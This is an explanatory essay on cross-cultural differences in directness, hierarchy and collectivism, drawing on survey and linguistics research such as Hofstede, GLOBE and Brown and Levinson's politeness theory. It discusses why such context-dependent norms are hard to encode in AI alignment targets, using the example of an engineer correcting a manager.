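# Cross-cultural differences in norms and the difficulty of encoding context-dependent values in AI systems

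## What are norms, values and contexts, and what does it mean to encode them?

People in different cultures have different expectations about how plainly to criticise someone, how much to defer to rank, and how far to put group harmony ahead of one member's opinion. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict and produce text, now answer people from many of these cultures. Their developers therefore decide, deliberately or by default, which expectations a model follows in each situation. Encoding context-dependent values means representing those decisions in a form the model can act on. This work draws on decades of psychological and sociological research measuring cultural differences, and on newer research into how training shapes a model's behaviour.

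### Norms and values

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a kind of situation, and breaking it brings disapproval. Most norms are informal. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) describes norms as rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community, which can influence behaviour without being written down.

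A norm differs from a habit because it depends on what people expect others to do and think. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe both that others follow it and that others think one ought to. A student who calls her teacher "Professor" because the other students do and she believes they would find a first name rude is following a norm. If she discovered that everyone else used his first name, she would probably drop the title.

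Because a norm rests on beliefs about other people, it can persist after people stop privately supporting it. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, all the landlords in a group told an interviewer that they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Anyone recording a community's norms therefore has to choose between asking people what they approve of and asking what they think their community expects. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore each question separately. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical.

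A value is something people consider important and use to guide and justify their choices, such as respect or honesty. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes values from norms in two ways. Values are abstract goals that apply across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm usually concerns a specific action, object or situation. People also rank their values by importance, and an action usually involves a trade-off among several of them. In one of Schwartz's examples, going to church may mean giving up some pleasure and independence for the sake of tradition and security.

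Respect for elders is a value in this sense. Using a title when speaking to an older colleague is a norm, because it concerns one act in one kind of situation and the rest of the office will think less of a newcomer who neglects it. Two communities could value respect for elders equally and still have different norms about titles, because one shows respect through formal address and the other by asking elders for advice. Following the norm also doesn't show that someone holds the value, since a newcomer may use the title only to stay out of trouble.

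Some AI researchers argue that values depend on context. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the quiet counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes. They add that a word such as "honesty" covers several distinct values, since two people who both prize it may pay attention to different things when they choose. People who become parents or doctors also develop values specific to those roles. Schwartz holds that a value stays the same while the norms around it vary, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues tie the value itself to a context. If they are right, a ranked list of abstract values leaves out much of what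 a model would need.

### Context, community and one difficult message

Context is everything about a situation that affects which behaviour is appropriate, including who is present and how they are related. It includes the cultural community, a group whose members share norms through long-term life together. Such a group may be smaller than a country, like an ethnic minority, or larger than one. Nationality alone does not reliably show which community someone belongs to, so Yao and colleagues also considered ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity, and included only participants for whom these indicated the same community.

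Much can depend on context, even in a small request. For example, a junior engineer might notice that a senior manager's figures are wrong and ask an AI assistant to draft a message telling him so, with the team copied in.

The assistant has to decide how direct to be, that is, how explicitly to state a request, refusal or criticism. The draft could begin "The load figures in your report are wrong; the correct ones are below" or "I may be misreading the table, but could you help me with the load figures?" A manager used to plain speech might take the second version for a question about the table and leave the error uncorrected. A manager used to hints might take the first as an insult.

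Cultures also differ in what researchers call power distance, the degree to which people expect and accept unequal power. Where it is high, the engineer might use the manager's title, apologise for troubling him and leave him to find the right figure himself. In a culture with low power distance, the same courtesies could look evasive, or even sarcastic.

Copying in the team raises a different issue, which is whether the team's harmony matters more than the correction. Giving priority to personal goals is usually called individualism, and giving priority to the goals and duties of one's group is usually called collectivism. An assistant attentive to harmony might suggest sending the manager a private note first. But the team may be about to base work on those figures, so concern for the group can also favour telling everyone at once.

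The assistant cannot avoid these choices, because any message it drafts will be blunt and deferential to some degree. But the request contains nothing about the country, the firm or how well the two people know each other.

### How a language model acquires its conduct

A language model acquires its conduct in stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, picking up grammar, facts and patterns in how people address superiors or deliver bad news. Developers then shape its conduct as an assistant through post-training, using methods that Klingefjord and colleagues summarise. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model sample answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid labellers compare possible answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting the labellers' preferences, and developers train the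 assistant to give answers that score well. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to produce the comparisons. The last stage is the instructions given at the time of use, which change the model's answers in that conversation but not the trained model. For example, a company may tell its assistant to be formal, and the engineer may add that her manager dislikes surprises.

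Norms can enter at every stage without anyone stating them. A labeller who picks the gentler of two drafts passes on a norm about bluntness, but the record contains only which draft she picked, not her reason or the kind of office she had in mind.

### Alignment targets and context labels

An alignment target is the explicit statement or data that specifies what developers should train a model to do. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more technically as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function, which is a numerical score that developers train the model to increase. A file of labellers' comparisons or a written list of principles can serve as an alignment target.

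General principles give an AI system weak guidance in a case like the engineer's. Klingefjord and colleagues examined a public consultation in which participants voted on principles for an AI system. Statements with wide support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Some of these statements resemble policies and others resemble vague hopes. When two principles conflict, as honesty and tact do in the engineer's message, the list gives no way to decide which has priority.

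One remedy is to pair each norm with a context label, a short tag such as a country, a topic or a brief description that a system can use to decide which norm or value to apply. Klingefjord and colleagues use labels such as "When advising someone in distress". Yao and colleagues collected such pairs by having participants choose a topic and complete sentences about what people in their culture should do or avoid. In their sample entry, the topic is respect for elders and obligations to parents, the community is Singapore, and the norm is that people should care for their parents' well-being as part of their family responsibilities.

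For the engineer's case, a pair might join the label "correcting a superior in front of colleagues" to the norm "raise the error as a question and let him confirm it". Another community could attach a different norm to the same label, such as "state the error and the correct figure in the first line". Developers could use the pair in training, by scoring drafts on whether they follow the norm, or at the time of use, by having the system find the label that best fits a request and apply its norm. Either way, much depends on the choice of label, because the engineer's request also fits "reporting a technical error", whose norm may well favour bluntness. Klingefjord and colleagues go beyond simple pairs by recording which of two values people judge wiser in a given context, in a structure they call a moral graph.

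Such efforts aim for cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers or conduct match the judgments of a given cultural community. Yao and colleagues' definition uses the whole distribution of a community's judgments. If a third of a community wanted the blunt draft, a model that always produced the gentle one would be imperfectly aligned with that community.

### Three surveys of values

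To check a model against a community, researchers need a record of that community's judgments, which they often take from one of three survey instruments. All three yield country scores, each a single number for a whole country, calculated from the answers of the people sampled there.

The World Values Survey covers the widest range of subjects. Respondents answer questions about family, religion, work, politics and trust, such as whether most people can be trusted or which qualities children should learn at home. According to *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021), the survey uses nationally representative samples and had completed seven waves since the 1980s, about five years apart. A country's score may be the average answer to one question or an index built from several. Answers to some questions depend on conditions at the time of the survey. One well-known set,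 by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, has people choose among goals for their country, including "fighting rising prices". Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, cites research showing that replacing that option with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialist.

Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of his study of IBM employees, which he published in 1980. The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 content questions, four for each of six dimensions that include power distance and individualism. Many are about work, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect or to be consulted by the boss. In one question, which comes close to the engineer's predicament, respondents rate how often, in their experience, subordinates are afraid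 to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Their answers describe what they have seen, which is evidence about a norm but not the norm itself.

Gerlach and Eriksson explain how the answers become a country score. Researchers average each question over the country's respondents, reverse the scale where necessary, multiply by fixed weights and add up. For power distance this comes to

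35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant,

where m20 is the average answer to the question about fear of contradicting the boss, m07 and m02 are the averages for being consulted and for having a boss one can respect, m23 is the average for a statement that nobody should have two bosses, and the constant shifts every country alike. If the average answer on fear is one step higher in one country than in another, and the rest are equal, its score is 25 points higher. Hofstede's published table, as it appears in LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory*, gives Singapore 74, Japan 54, the United States 40 and Austria 11. The numbers have meaning only in comparison with one another, and they describe countries, not persons.

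Hofstede's published scores and new scores from the 2013 questionnaire are not interchangeable. Gerlach and Eriksson asked 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries the questions on three dimensions. The new country scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.17 for power distance and 0.23 for individualism, below the 0.60 the researchers considered adequate. The four questions within each dimension also did not vary together across countries, even when the researchers restricted the sample to female students aged 18 to 28 to make the national groups more alike.

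Schwartz's two questionnaires measure the importance a person gives to ten broad values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In the longer one, respondents rate 56 items as "guiding principles in your life". In the short version, which takes about five minutes, they read 21 brief portraits of people and judge how similar each person is to themselves. In the longer questionnaire, "honoring parents and elders" and "politeness" count towards conformity and "honest" towards benevolence, so the engineer's message puts items from two of the ten values in conflict. Some people rate nearly everything as important, and researchers correct for this, for example by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their answers. The corrected answers show the relative weight of each value, and averaging them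 over a sample gives a country ten scores.

Yao and colleagues tested how well such a profile predicts which values people put first in a particular case. Participants completed the short questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete questions about topics such as family and work. For pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a concrete question, the questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because a language model translated the values participants named into Schwartz's ten categories, and its mistakes would push the result towards 50%.

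## How do norms of directness and hierarchy differ across cultures?

Value surveys record what people find important, but not how they would word a message to a manager. Linguists who study directness therefore collect wording, by recording conversations or by asking people to write what they would say.

### Requests in five languages

The best-known comparison is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which a group of linguists began in the early 1980s. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as apologising or making a request. *Cross-cultural pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) collects the project's studies of requests and apologies.

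The project's participants, mostly university students, filled in a discourse completion test, a set of written dialogues, each with one line missing and preceded by a short description of the setting and the speakers. In one item, a student's flatmate has left their kitchen in a mess and guests are coming to dinner. The participant writes what the student says, and the printed dialogue continues with the flatmate agreeing to clean up, so the missing line has to be a request. In other items, a student wants to borrow a classmate's notes, someone wants a lift home from people on her street, a police officer wants a driver to move a car, and a professor wants a student to give a presentation a week early. Because everyone responded to the same scenes, the researchers could compare languages, as well as what speakers of one language wrote to a flatmate and to a stranger.

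The researchers set aside greetings, reasons and apologies and kept only the part of each answer that would count as a request on its own. They rated that part on a nine-step scale of how plainly the wording shows what the speaker wants. The table applies the scale to the engineer from the previous section, supposing she wants her manager to correct his figures.

| Level | Type of wording | Example |
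|---|---|---|
| Direct | Imperative | "Correct the load figures." |
| Direct | Naming the request | "I am asking you to correct the load figures." |
| Direct | Naming it with a hedge | "I would like to ask you to correct the load figures." |
| Direct | Stating an obligation | "You will have to correct the load figures." |
| Direct | Stating a wish | "I want you to correct the load figures." |
| Conventionally indirect | Suggestion | "How about correcting the load figures?" |
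| Conventionally indirect | Asking about ability or willingness | "Could you correct the load figures?" |
| Hint | Strong hint | "The load figures don't match the test results." |
| Hint | Mild hint | "I have been going through the test results again." |

Blum-Kulka and House compared the requests that participants wrote for the same five scenes in five languages. About 10% of the requests in Australian English were direct, compared with roughly 20% in German, 25% in Canadian French, a third in Hebrew and 40% in Argentinian Spanish. Conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in all five languages, and hints were the rarest. The groups therefore differed in how often they used each kind of request, and an assistant that wrote only imperatives for Argentinian users would not match most of the requests that Argentinian participants wrote.

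Speakers of the five languages differed in how direct they were in any given situation, but they tended to become more or less direct in the same situations. The situations varied in how much authority the speaker had, from a police officer ordering a driver to move to someone asking near-strangers for a lift.

Less direct wording is not necessarily more polite. CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, cautions in *Australian English Requests*, its summary of the project's early results, that Australians' indirectness doesn't make them more polite than other speakers. Their requests often use routine phrases such as "could you" or "would you mind", which listeners recognise as requests at once. In Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, English and Hebrew speakers both rated hints as the most indirect wording, but rated conventionally indirect requests,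 such as "could you", as the most polite. She argues that a hint makes the listener work out what the speaker wants, whereas "could you" appears indirect without requiring that effort. The engineer's manager may therefore find "could you check the load figures?" more courteous than a remark about test results that he has to decipher.

Written tests also have a known weakness in that they leave out the other person's replies. In conversation, a speaker can begin with a hint, see how the other person reacts and become more explicit only if necessary. *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research* describes a comparison of Japanese and English speakers that used both a discourse completion test and a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the completion test, the Japanese speakers were more direct than the Americans, contrary to the usual description of Japanese conversation as vague and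 considerate of the listener. The two methods also gave significantly different results within each language. A ranking of languages by directness from one written test is therefore weak evidence about how people speak, though it is closer to the case of the engineer, who is also writing.

### A formula for politeness

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson offered a general explanation for such choices in *Politeness* (1987). They start from the idea of face, which covers two wishes that they attribute to everyone: that others approve of them, and that others not impose on them. A criticism threatens the wish for approval, and a request threatens the wish for freedom from imposition. Brown and Levinson call both face-threatening acts. They estimate how serious such an act is by adding three quantities:

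W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers this kind of act. As W grows, speakers become more cautious. At the lowest weights they speak plainly. At higher weights they add signs of friendliness, then signs of deference that leave the hearer a way out, then only hint, and at the highest weights they say nothing.

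To apply this to the engineer's case with invented numbers, suppose that D, P and R each run from 1 to 5 and that people switch from open statements to hints when their sum, W, reaches 10. In culture A, the engineer and her manager are fairly familiar (D = 2), his rank gives him little power over her (P = 2), and correcting a colleague with the team copied in is a minor matter (R = 2). W is 6, so she can write "I think the load figures are wrong; could you check them?" In culture B, they are equally familiar (D = 2), but his rank gives him much more power over her (P = 5) and correcting someone in front of others is a serious act (R = 4). W is 11, so she hints, perhaps by asking him to help her understand the test results.

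In culture B, she could also change the act by taking the team off the message. R might then fall to 2 and W to 9, which is low enough for a deferential but open question. Under the formula, a private note can therefore work better than vaguer wording.

But the sum can hide important differences. In a culture C where the pair are strangers (D = 4), rank counts for little (P = 2) and public correction is very serious (R = 5), W is also 11. Replacing the manager with a junior colleague would change a great deal in culture B and almost nothing in culture C. Someone who recorded only that engineers in both cultures hint would predict the wrong behaviour when the recipient changed.

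Brown and Levinson did not say how to measure power, distance and imposition, and their theory does not require that the three simply add up. In 1992, the psychologists Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-nam Yang tested the theory by having Americans and South Koreans word requests in situations that varied in all three. The participants' wording broadly followed the theory. Cultural differences came partly from how the two groups perceived power and distance, and partly from how much weight they gave them. This supports the choice of the three quantities more than the formula, which contains no weights.

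### Honorifics and rank

The linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto raised a more basic objection based on Japanese. Japanese speakers have to choose among verb forms that show the relationship between the people involved, even when nobody's face is at risk. Matsumoto's example is the sentence "Today is Saturday", which ends in *da* when said to a close friend, *desu* when said to someone to whom the speaker owes politeness, and *de gozaimasu* on very formal occasions. The sentence is neither a request nor a criticism, so there is no face-threatening act to apply the formula to.

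In one of Ide's (1989) examples, a Japanese student who mentions that a professor read something would normally use an honorific form of "read", because the plain form would be inappropriate for someone in the student's position. Ide calls this *wakimae*, or discernment, which means recognising one's place in a situation and using the forms it requires. She contrasts it with volition, in which a speaker chooses a strategy to achieve a purpose. In her view, Brown and Levinson described volition and mistook it for all of politeness. In an earlier study with Beverly Hill and other colleagues, she asked Japanese and American students how they would ask various people for a pen. The Japanese students' answers fell into two fairly distinct groups of forms, one for people such as professors and one for friends, while the Americans' answers were spread more widely.

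Defenders of the formula reply that it already accounts for rank. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued in 2004 that a superior's high P, together with a high D, makes W large whatever the speaker says. In the invented numbers for culture B, a remark about the day of the week might have R = 1, and W would still be 8. Fukada and Asato also argued that leaving out an expected honorific itself offends the superior, so even a neutral sentence threatens face if it is in the wrong form.

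This reply accounts for the honorific in "Today is Saturday", but it makes the formula much less informative. If P and D alone determine the form, the content of the sentence no longer matters, which is close to what Ide and Matsumoto said. The two accounts may describe different aspects of the same sentence. Someone asking a professor for information in Japanese can say *oshiete kudasai* or the much more tentative *oshiete itadakenai deshō ka*. Both are honorific, as rank requires, but the speaker can choose the second for a larger favour.

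A writing assistant can keep an English message neutral without deciding how the writer and reader rank. In Japanese it has to pick a verb ending, and every ending implies something about their relationship. If the user doesn't mention the reader's position, the assistant has to ask or guess. Researchers have tested language models on ritual politeness, where similar obligations apply.

### Direct criticism and indirect requests

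Requests are the best-studied speech act, but how directly people make them can be a misleading measure of how direct their culture is in general. Tamar Katriel's *Talking Straight* (1986) describes a style that Israelis call *dugri*, in which a speaker openly voices disagreement or criticism that the listener would prefer not to hear. People who value the style regard it as sincere, and holding back can seem evasive to them. Yet about two thirds of the Hebrew requests in the speech-act project were not direct, and Blum-Kulka's Hebrew speakers, like her English speakers, considered bare imperatives impolite. An Israeli engineer might therefore write "these figures are wrong" and, in the next line, "could you send a new version?" Hebrew speakers were still more direct than Australians in their requests, so the difference between their criticism and their requests is one of degree.

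Rank can reverse the usual expectation that Americans criticise more directly than Japanese speakers. Leslie Beebe and Tomoko Takahashi (1989) compared how Americans and Japanese speakers of English responded to people of higher and lower status. With lower-status people, the Americans tended to soften criticism with praise, while the Japanese speakers were often blunter. A rule that Japanese speakers criticise indirectly would suit a junior engineer's message to her manager but could be wrong for the manager's reply.

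*The Culture Map* (2014), a popular guide by Erin Meyer of the business school INSEAD, rates countries separately on how explicitly people communicate and how directly they give negative feedback. In her account, Americans are explicit about most things but wrap criticism in praise, while the French communicate less explicitly and criticise more openly. Her ratings rest largely on interviews and her experience of training managers, so they are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for establishing where any country stands.

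### High-context and low-context communication

The idea that whole cultures are direct or indirect owes much to the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), he distinguished high-context communication, in which most of the information is in the setting or already known to the people involved, from low-context communication, in which most of it is in the words. For example, twins who grew up together can communicate in a few words, while lawyers in a courtroom have to spell things out. Hall placed Japan, China and the Arab countries towards the high-context end, and German-speaking Switzerland, Germany and Scandinavia towards the low-context end.

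Hall did not explain how he arrived at this order, and later researchers often repeated it without testing it. Peter Cardon (2008) reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication from 1990 to 2006 and found that the theory was among the most cited in the field but had almost no empirical validation. Markus Kittler, David Rygl and Alex Mackinnon (2011) traced the country classifications used in research and found similarly little evidence behind them.

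Studies have supported parts of the idea. Holtgraves (1997) developed a questionnaire that asks people how often they express themselves indirectly and how often they look for hidden meanings in what others say, and found that Koreans scored higher than Americans. William Gudykunst and colleagues (1996) measured high-context and low-context styles in Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Whether people saw themselves as independent individuals or as parts of relationships predicted their style better than their country's overall individualism did.

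The difference also depends on the setting. Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks and colleagues (2003) found that Americans paid less attention to indirect meaning at work than outside it, while East Asian participants did not, so the gap between the groups was larger at work. Hall's distinction is still useful for describing a conversation, such as one between colleagues who have shared an office for ten years. Applied to a whole country, it gives an assistant little help in interpreting a particular message, because the same American engineer may catch a hint from a friend and miss the same hint from her manager.

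### Measuring hierarchy

Power distance extends the P in Brown and Levinson's formula, the listener's power over the speaker, to a whole society. According to LibreTexts, parents in countries with high power distance expect children to obey without question, and people assume that bosses will decide without consulting staff. In countries with low power distance, children may argue with their parents, and subordinates expect their boss to ask for their views.

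Hofstede's power distance index measures expectations about hierarchy. The 2013 survey calculates it as 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C, where C is a constant that researchers choose to put the scores in a convenient range. The terms m07 and m02 are average answers to questions about importance, scored from 1 for "of utmost importance" to 5 for "of very little or no importance", so a higher average means that people care less.

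In the more hierarchical of two invented countries, respondents give less weight to being consulted by their boss (m07 = 2.6) than to having a boss they can respect (m02 = 1.8). They say subordinates are fairly often afraid to contradict the boss (m20 = 3.4), and they lean towards agreeing that nobody should have two bosses (m23 = 2.4). The index is 35 × 0.8 + 25 × 1.0 = 53, plus C. In the more egalitarian country, the averages are m07 = 1.9, m02 = 2.1, m20 = 2.6 and m23 = 3.0, so the index is 35 × (−0.2) + 25 × (−0.4) = −17, plus C. With C set at 20, the countries score 73 and 3. This 70-point gap comes from differences of 0.3 to 0.8 of a step on five-step scales, so small shifts in how people interpret a question can change a country's score a lot.

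*Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a handout from the student-exchange organisation AFS-USA, lists power distance scores as high as 104 for Malaysia, with Mexico at 81. The data behind the published scores come from different times. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, IBM collected the first data between 1967 and 1973, and a study with an advertising agency extended the list to 102 countries in 2022.

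Gerlach and Eriksson used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely answers to the four questions in the 2013 version are related. The statistic approaches 1 when answers rise and fall together, and researchers commonly want at least 0.70. Hofstede's original three-question index had reached 0.84. The 2013 version scored −0.71, a negative value that arises when answers to some questions tend to rise as answers to others fall. Only the question about having two bosses had a moderate correlation with the published scores, at 0.54. The question about fear of contradicting the boss, which is closest to the engineer's problem, correlated at 0.14. Many of the student respondents may have had little experience of bosses, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

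A high score for a country is therefore poor evidence that a particular engineer there would hesitate to correct her manager. The *Dimension data matrix* page on Hofstede's website quotes him as saying that "dimensions do not exist" and describes them as products of the imagination that help people understand differences.

### What is and what should be

Hofstede's index mixes reports of what happens at work with statements of what people want. The GLOBE study, which Robert House and colleagues published as *Culture, Leadership, and Organizations* (2004), measured them separately. Its researchers surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies, who described their society on nine dimensions, both as it is ("practices") and as it should be ("values"). In one pair of questions on power distance, managers rated on a seven-point scale whether followers in their society are expected to obey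 their leaders without question or to question them when they disagree, and then used the same scale to rate what followers should do.

Averaged over the societies, power distance was 5.17 out of 7 in practice and 2.75 as an ideal. Even in societies with steep hierarchies, managers generally wanted less hierarchy. The two measures had a correlation of about −0.4 across societies, so places with more unequal practices tended to favour equality somewhat more strongly.

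Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn proposed in 2009 that the pattern reflects how people answer questions about what should be. People who already have plenty of something may not want much more of it, however highly they value it, and people who have too much hierarchy will want less. If so, the ideal scores record how far people want to move from their present situation, not how important equality is to them. GLOBE's researchers consider the ideal scores genuine measures of values. The correlation alone can't show which interpretation is right, since either could produce it.

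If an assistant follows the practices score when helping with the engineer's message, it will have her defer to the manager, which may protect her standing. If it follows the ideals score, it will have her speak more openly, which many managers in her society say they would prefer but the people around her may still punish.

### Having no say in a decision

Surveys show that cultures differ in how much hierarchy people expect, but not how people react when a superior ignores their views. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) examined this reaction in four studies of voice, the chance to give input into a decision. Earlier studies, mostly American, had found that people respond badly to decisions in which they had little voice. Brockner and colleagues predicted a weaker reaction where people accept unequal power, because leaving them out doesn't violate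 a norm there.

In the first experiment, 136 business students at Columbia University and 118 students on an English-language trade programme in China read about a company that was reorganising. Some read that a new manager repeatedly consulted staff before deciding, others read that the manager decided alone and then announced the result, and a control group read nothing about the manager's style. Participants then rated how committed they would feel to the company. The second experiment had no control group and compared 183 American and 114 Mexican business students, who read the story in their own languages. The table gives the average commitment.

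| Experiment | Country | No say | Consulted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (scale 1 to 5) | United States | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| First (scale 1 to 5) | China | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Second (scale 1 to 7) | United States | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Second (scale 1 to 7) | Mexico | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Students in every country studied preferred the manager who consulted them. Commitment was almost the same in the United States and China when the manager consulted them, but it fell much more among the Americans when the manager did not. If employees respond as these students did, a manager who asks an assistant to draft an announcement of a decision already made risks losing more commitment from an American team than from a Chinese one.

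The groups also understood the same story differently. When asked whether the manager who consulted nobody had tried to involve them, the Americans averaged 1.60 on a five-point scale and the Chinese 2.90. The cultural difference is therefore partly about what people count as being left out. But when Brockner and colleagues sorted participants by how much say they thought they had, perceived say was still more strongly linked to commitment among the Americans than among the Chinese. In the Mexican comparison, the corresponding difference was not statistically significant.

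In their third study, Brockner and colleagues used real disputes instead of an invented company. They asked 244 German and 206 Hong Kong students to recall a recent quarrel and say how far the other person had considered their views and how satisfied they were with the outcome. The correlation between voice and satisfaction was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. Since these were memories, people who were happy with the result may have remembered having more of a say than they did.

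The researchers also measured each participant's own beliefs about power, with statements such as "People are better off not questioning the decisions of those in authority". In the Mexican and Hong Kong comparisons, these beliefs accounted for the difference between countries, and nationality had no reliable effect beyond them. The Chinese comparison was less clear, because neither nationality nor personal beliefs had a significant effect when the analysis included both. The belief questions also had low internal consistency in that experiment, with an alpha of only 0.26 within each country.

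The last study surveyed 253 employees of one pharmaceutical manufacturer in Guangzhou, China. Among employees who were less accepting of hierarchy, those who felt they had more say were more committed to the company (correlation 0.38) and more satisfied with their jobs (0.35). Among those more accepting of hierarchy, the correlations were close to zero. Differences within a country can therefore matter as much as average differences between countries.

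The cultural effects were modest. Adding the interaction between voice and culture, or between voice and personal beliefs, explained an additional 1% to 4% of the variation in people's answers. Other research that Brockner and colleagues review was also mixed. Two studies by Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo found that people who felt heard judged a dispute fairer to about the same extent in high and low power-distance cultures. This is compatible with the cultural differences Brockner and colleagues found if people across cultures regard being heard as fair but differ in how much they resent not being heard.

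Comparing countries cannot show that beliefs about hierarchy cause people's reactions to having no say, because countries differ in many other ways. Van den Bos, Brockner, van den Oudenalder and other colleagues randomly assigned participants to situations with cues that emphasised either high or low power distance. Those who received the high power-distance cues reacted less strongly to having no say, as people from high power-distance countries did. Cues in a situation can therefore change how a person reacts, so the right wording for an engineer's message may depend on her office as well as her home country.

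## How far do cultures differ in putting the group first?

People have obligations to relatives, friends and peers at work, and cultures may differ in how far these come before a person's own plans. Researchers call this difference individualism versus collectivism, and it dominates research on culture. *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* cites a review of more than 500 studies of culture in the workplace, in which individualism and collectivism accounted for about 88% of reported effects.

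### Hofstede's and Triandis's definitions

*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) summarizes Hofstede's definition of individualism as putting rights above duties, looking after oneself and one's immediate family, valuing autonomy, and basing one's identity on personal accomplishments. Hofstede treated collectivism as the other end of the same scale, so a country low in individualism was collectivist by definition.

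His survey questions are narrower than his definition. In the 2013 questionnaire, the individualism index is

35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + a constant,

where the terms are average ratings of the importance of job security (m04), time for personal or home life (m01), a job that family and friends respect (m09) and interesting work (m06). Lower ratings again mean greater importance, so a country scores high if its respondents put personal time ahead of security and interesting work ahead of their family's respect. None of the four questions is about helping anyone. On Hofstede's published scale, the United States scores 91 and India 48, according to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*. Japan scores 46.

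The psychologist Harry Triandis described the difference more fully in *Individualism and Collectivism* (1995). Collectivists, in his account, see themselves as parts of groups such as a family, tribe or workplace. They act mainly on the norms and duties of those groups, put the groups' goals ahead of their own and keep up relationships even when they give more than they get. Individualists see themselves as independent, act on their own preferences and rights, and leave relationships when the effort outweighs the benefit. Collectivists' duties are to particular groups, so someone who would do anything for a cousin may feel no duty to a stranger.

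Triandis also distinguished horizontal cultures, in which people regard one another as equals, from vertical ones, in which they accept rank or competition. He considered Sweden horizontal and the United States vertical, although both are individualist.

Researchers have measured these ideas with many different questionnaires. Oyserman and her co-authors sorted the questions in 27 of them by subject. Among those that measured collectivism, 85% had questions about duty to the group, 57% about harmony and 17% about respect for hierarchy. Among those that measured individualism, 83% had questions about personal independence, but no other subject appeared in more than a third. Two studies of collectivism may therefore have measured different things.

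### Is helping a duty or a choice?

Joan Miller, David Bersoff and Robin Harwood studied the duty to help in *Perceptions of Social Responsibilities in India and in the United States* (1990). Indian and American children and adults considered stories in which someone fails to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor, and the person who failed to help was a parent, a best friend or a stranger, which made nine kinds of case.

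The Indian participants tended to see failing to help as a moral violation in all nine cases. The Americans tended to do so only when a life was at stake or when a parent ignored a child's moderately serious need. They more often saw the other cases, such as declining a friend's minor request, as a matter of personal choice.

*Culture and Moral Judgment* (Miller and Bersoff, 1992) compared how Indians and Americans resolve conflicts between helping someone and acting justly. In one dilemma, as described in *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* (Ren, Su and colleagues, 2016), a man taking a ring to his friend's wedding loses his train ticket. He has tried everything else, and must either steal a ticket from a rich man or miss the train and fail his friend. Indian participants were more likely to say that he should get the ring to the wedding, and Americans that he should not steal. Across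 the study, most Indians put the personal obligation first, while most Americans put justice first.

Neither choice in the ring dilemma benefits the man himself. He has to weigh a duty to someone close to him against a rule that protects everyone, including strangers. The Americans' answers therefore don't show that they put themselves first, which is how popular accounts often describe individualism.

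Miller and Bersoff found a related difference in 1998: Americans thought a person's responsibility to help a sibling or colleague depended on liking them, while Indians thought it did not. In *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, Miller, Goyal and Wice sum up this line of research as showing that Americans tend to treat such obligations as a personal choice, and Indians as a duty that comes with a role. The difference could affect everyday advice. If a woman asks an AI assistant whether she has to help her sister move house, an answer that begins "That's entirely up to you" treats helping as a personal choice, as Americans tend to.

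These studies compare only two countries, and they record what people think a character in a story should do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Adults in one country may also differ from its children. *Does Distance Matter?* reports experiments in which Americans judged whether people have an obligation to help someone who is suffering. The youngest children, aged about five, were far more likely to say yes than older children or adults, who mostly thought bystanders had no such obligation. This suggests that Americans may come to see helping as optional as they grow up, although the study compared different age groups and did not follow the same children over time.

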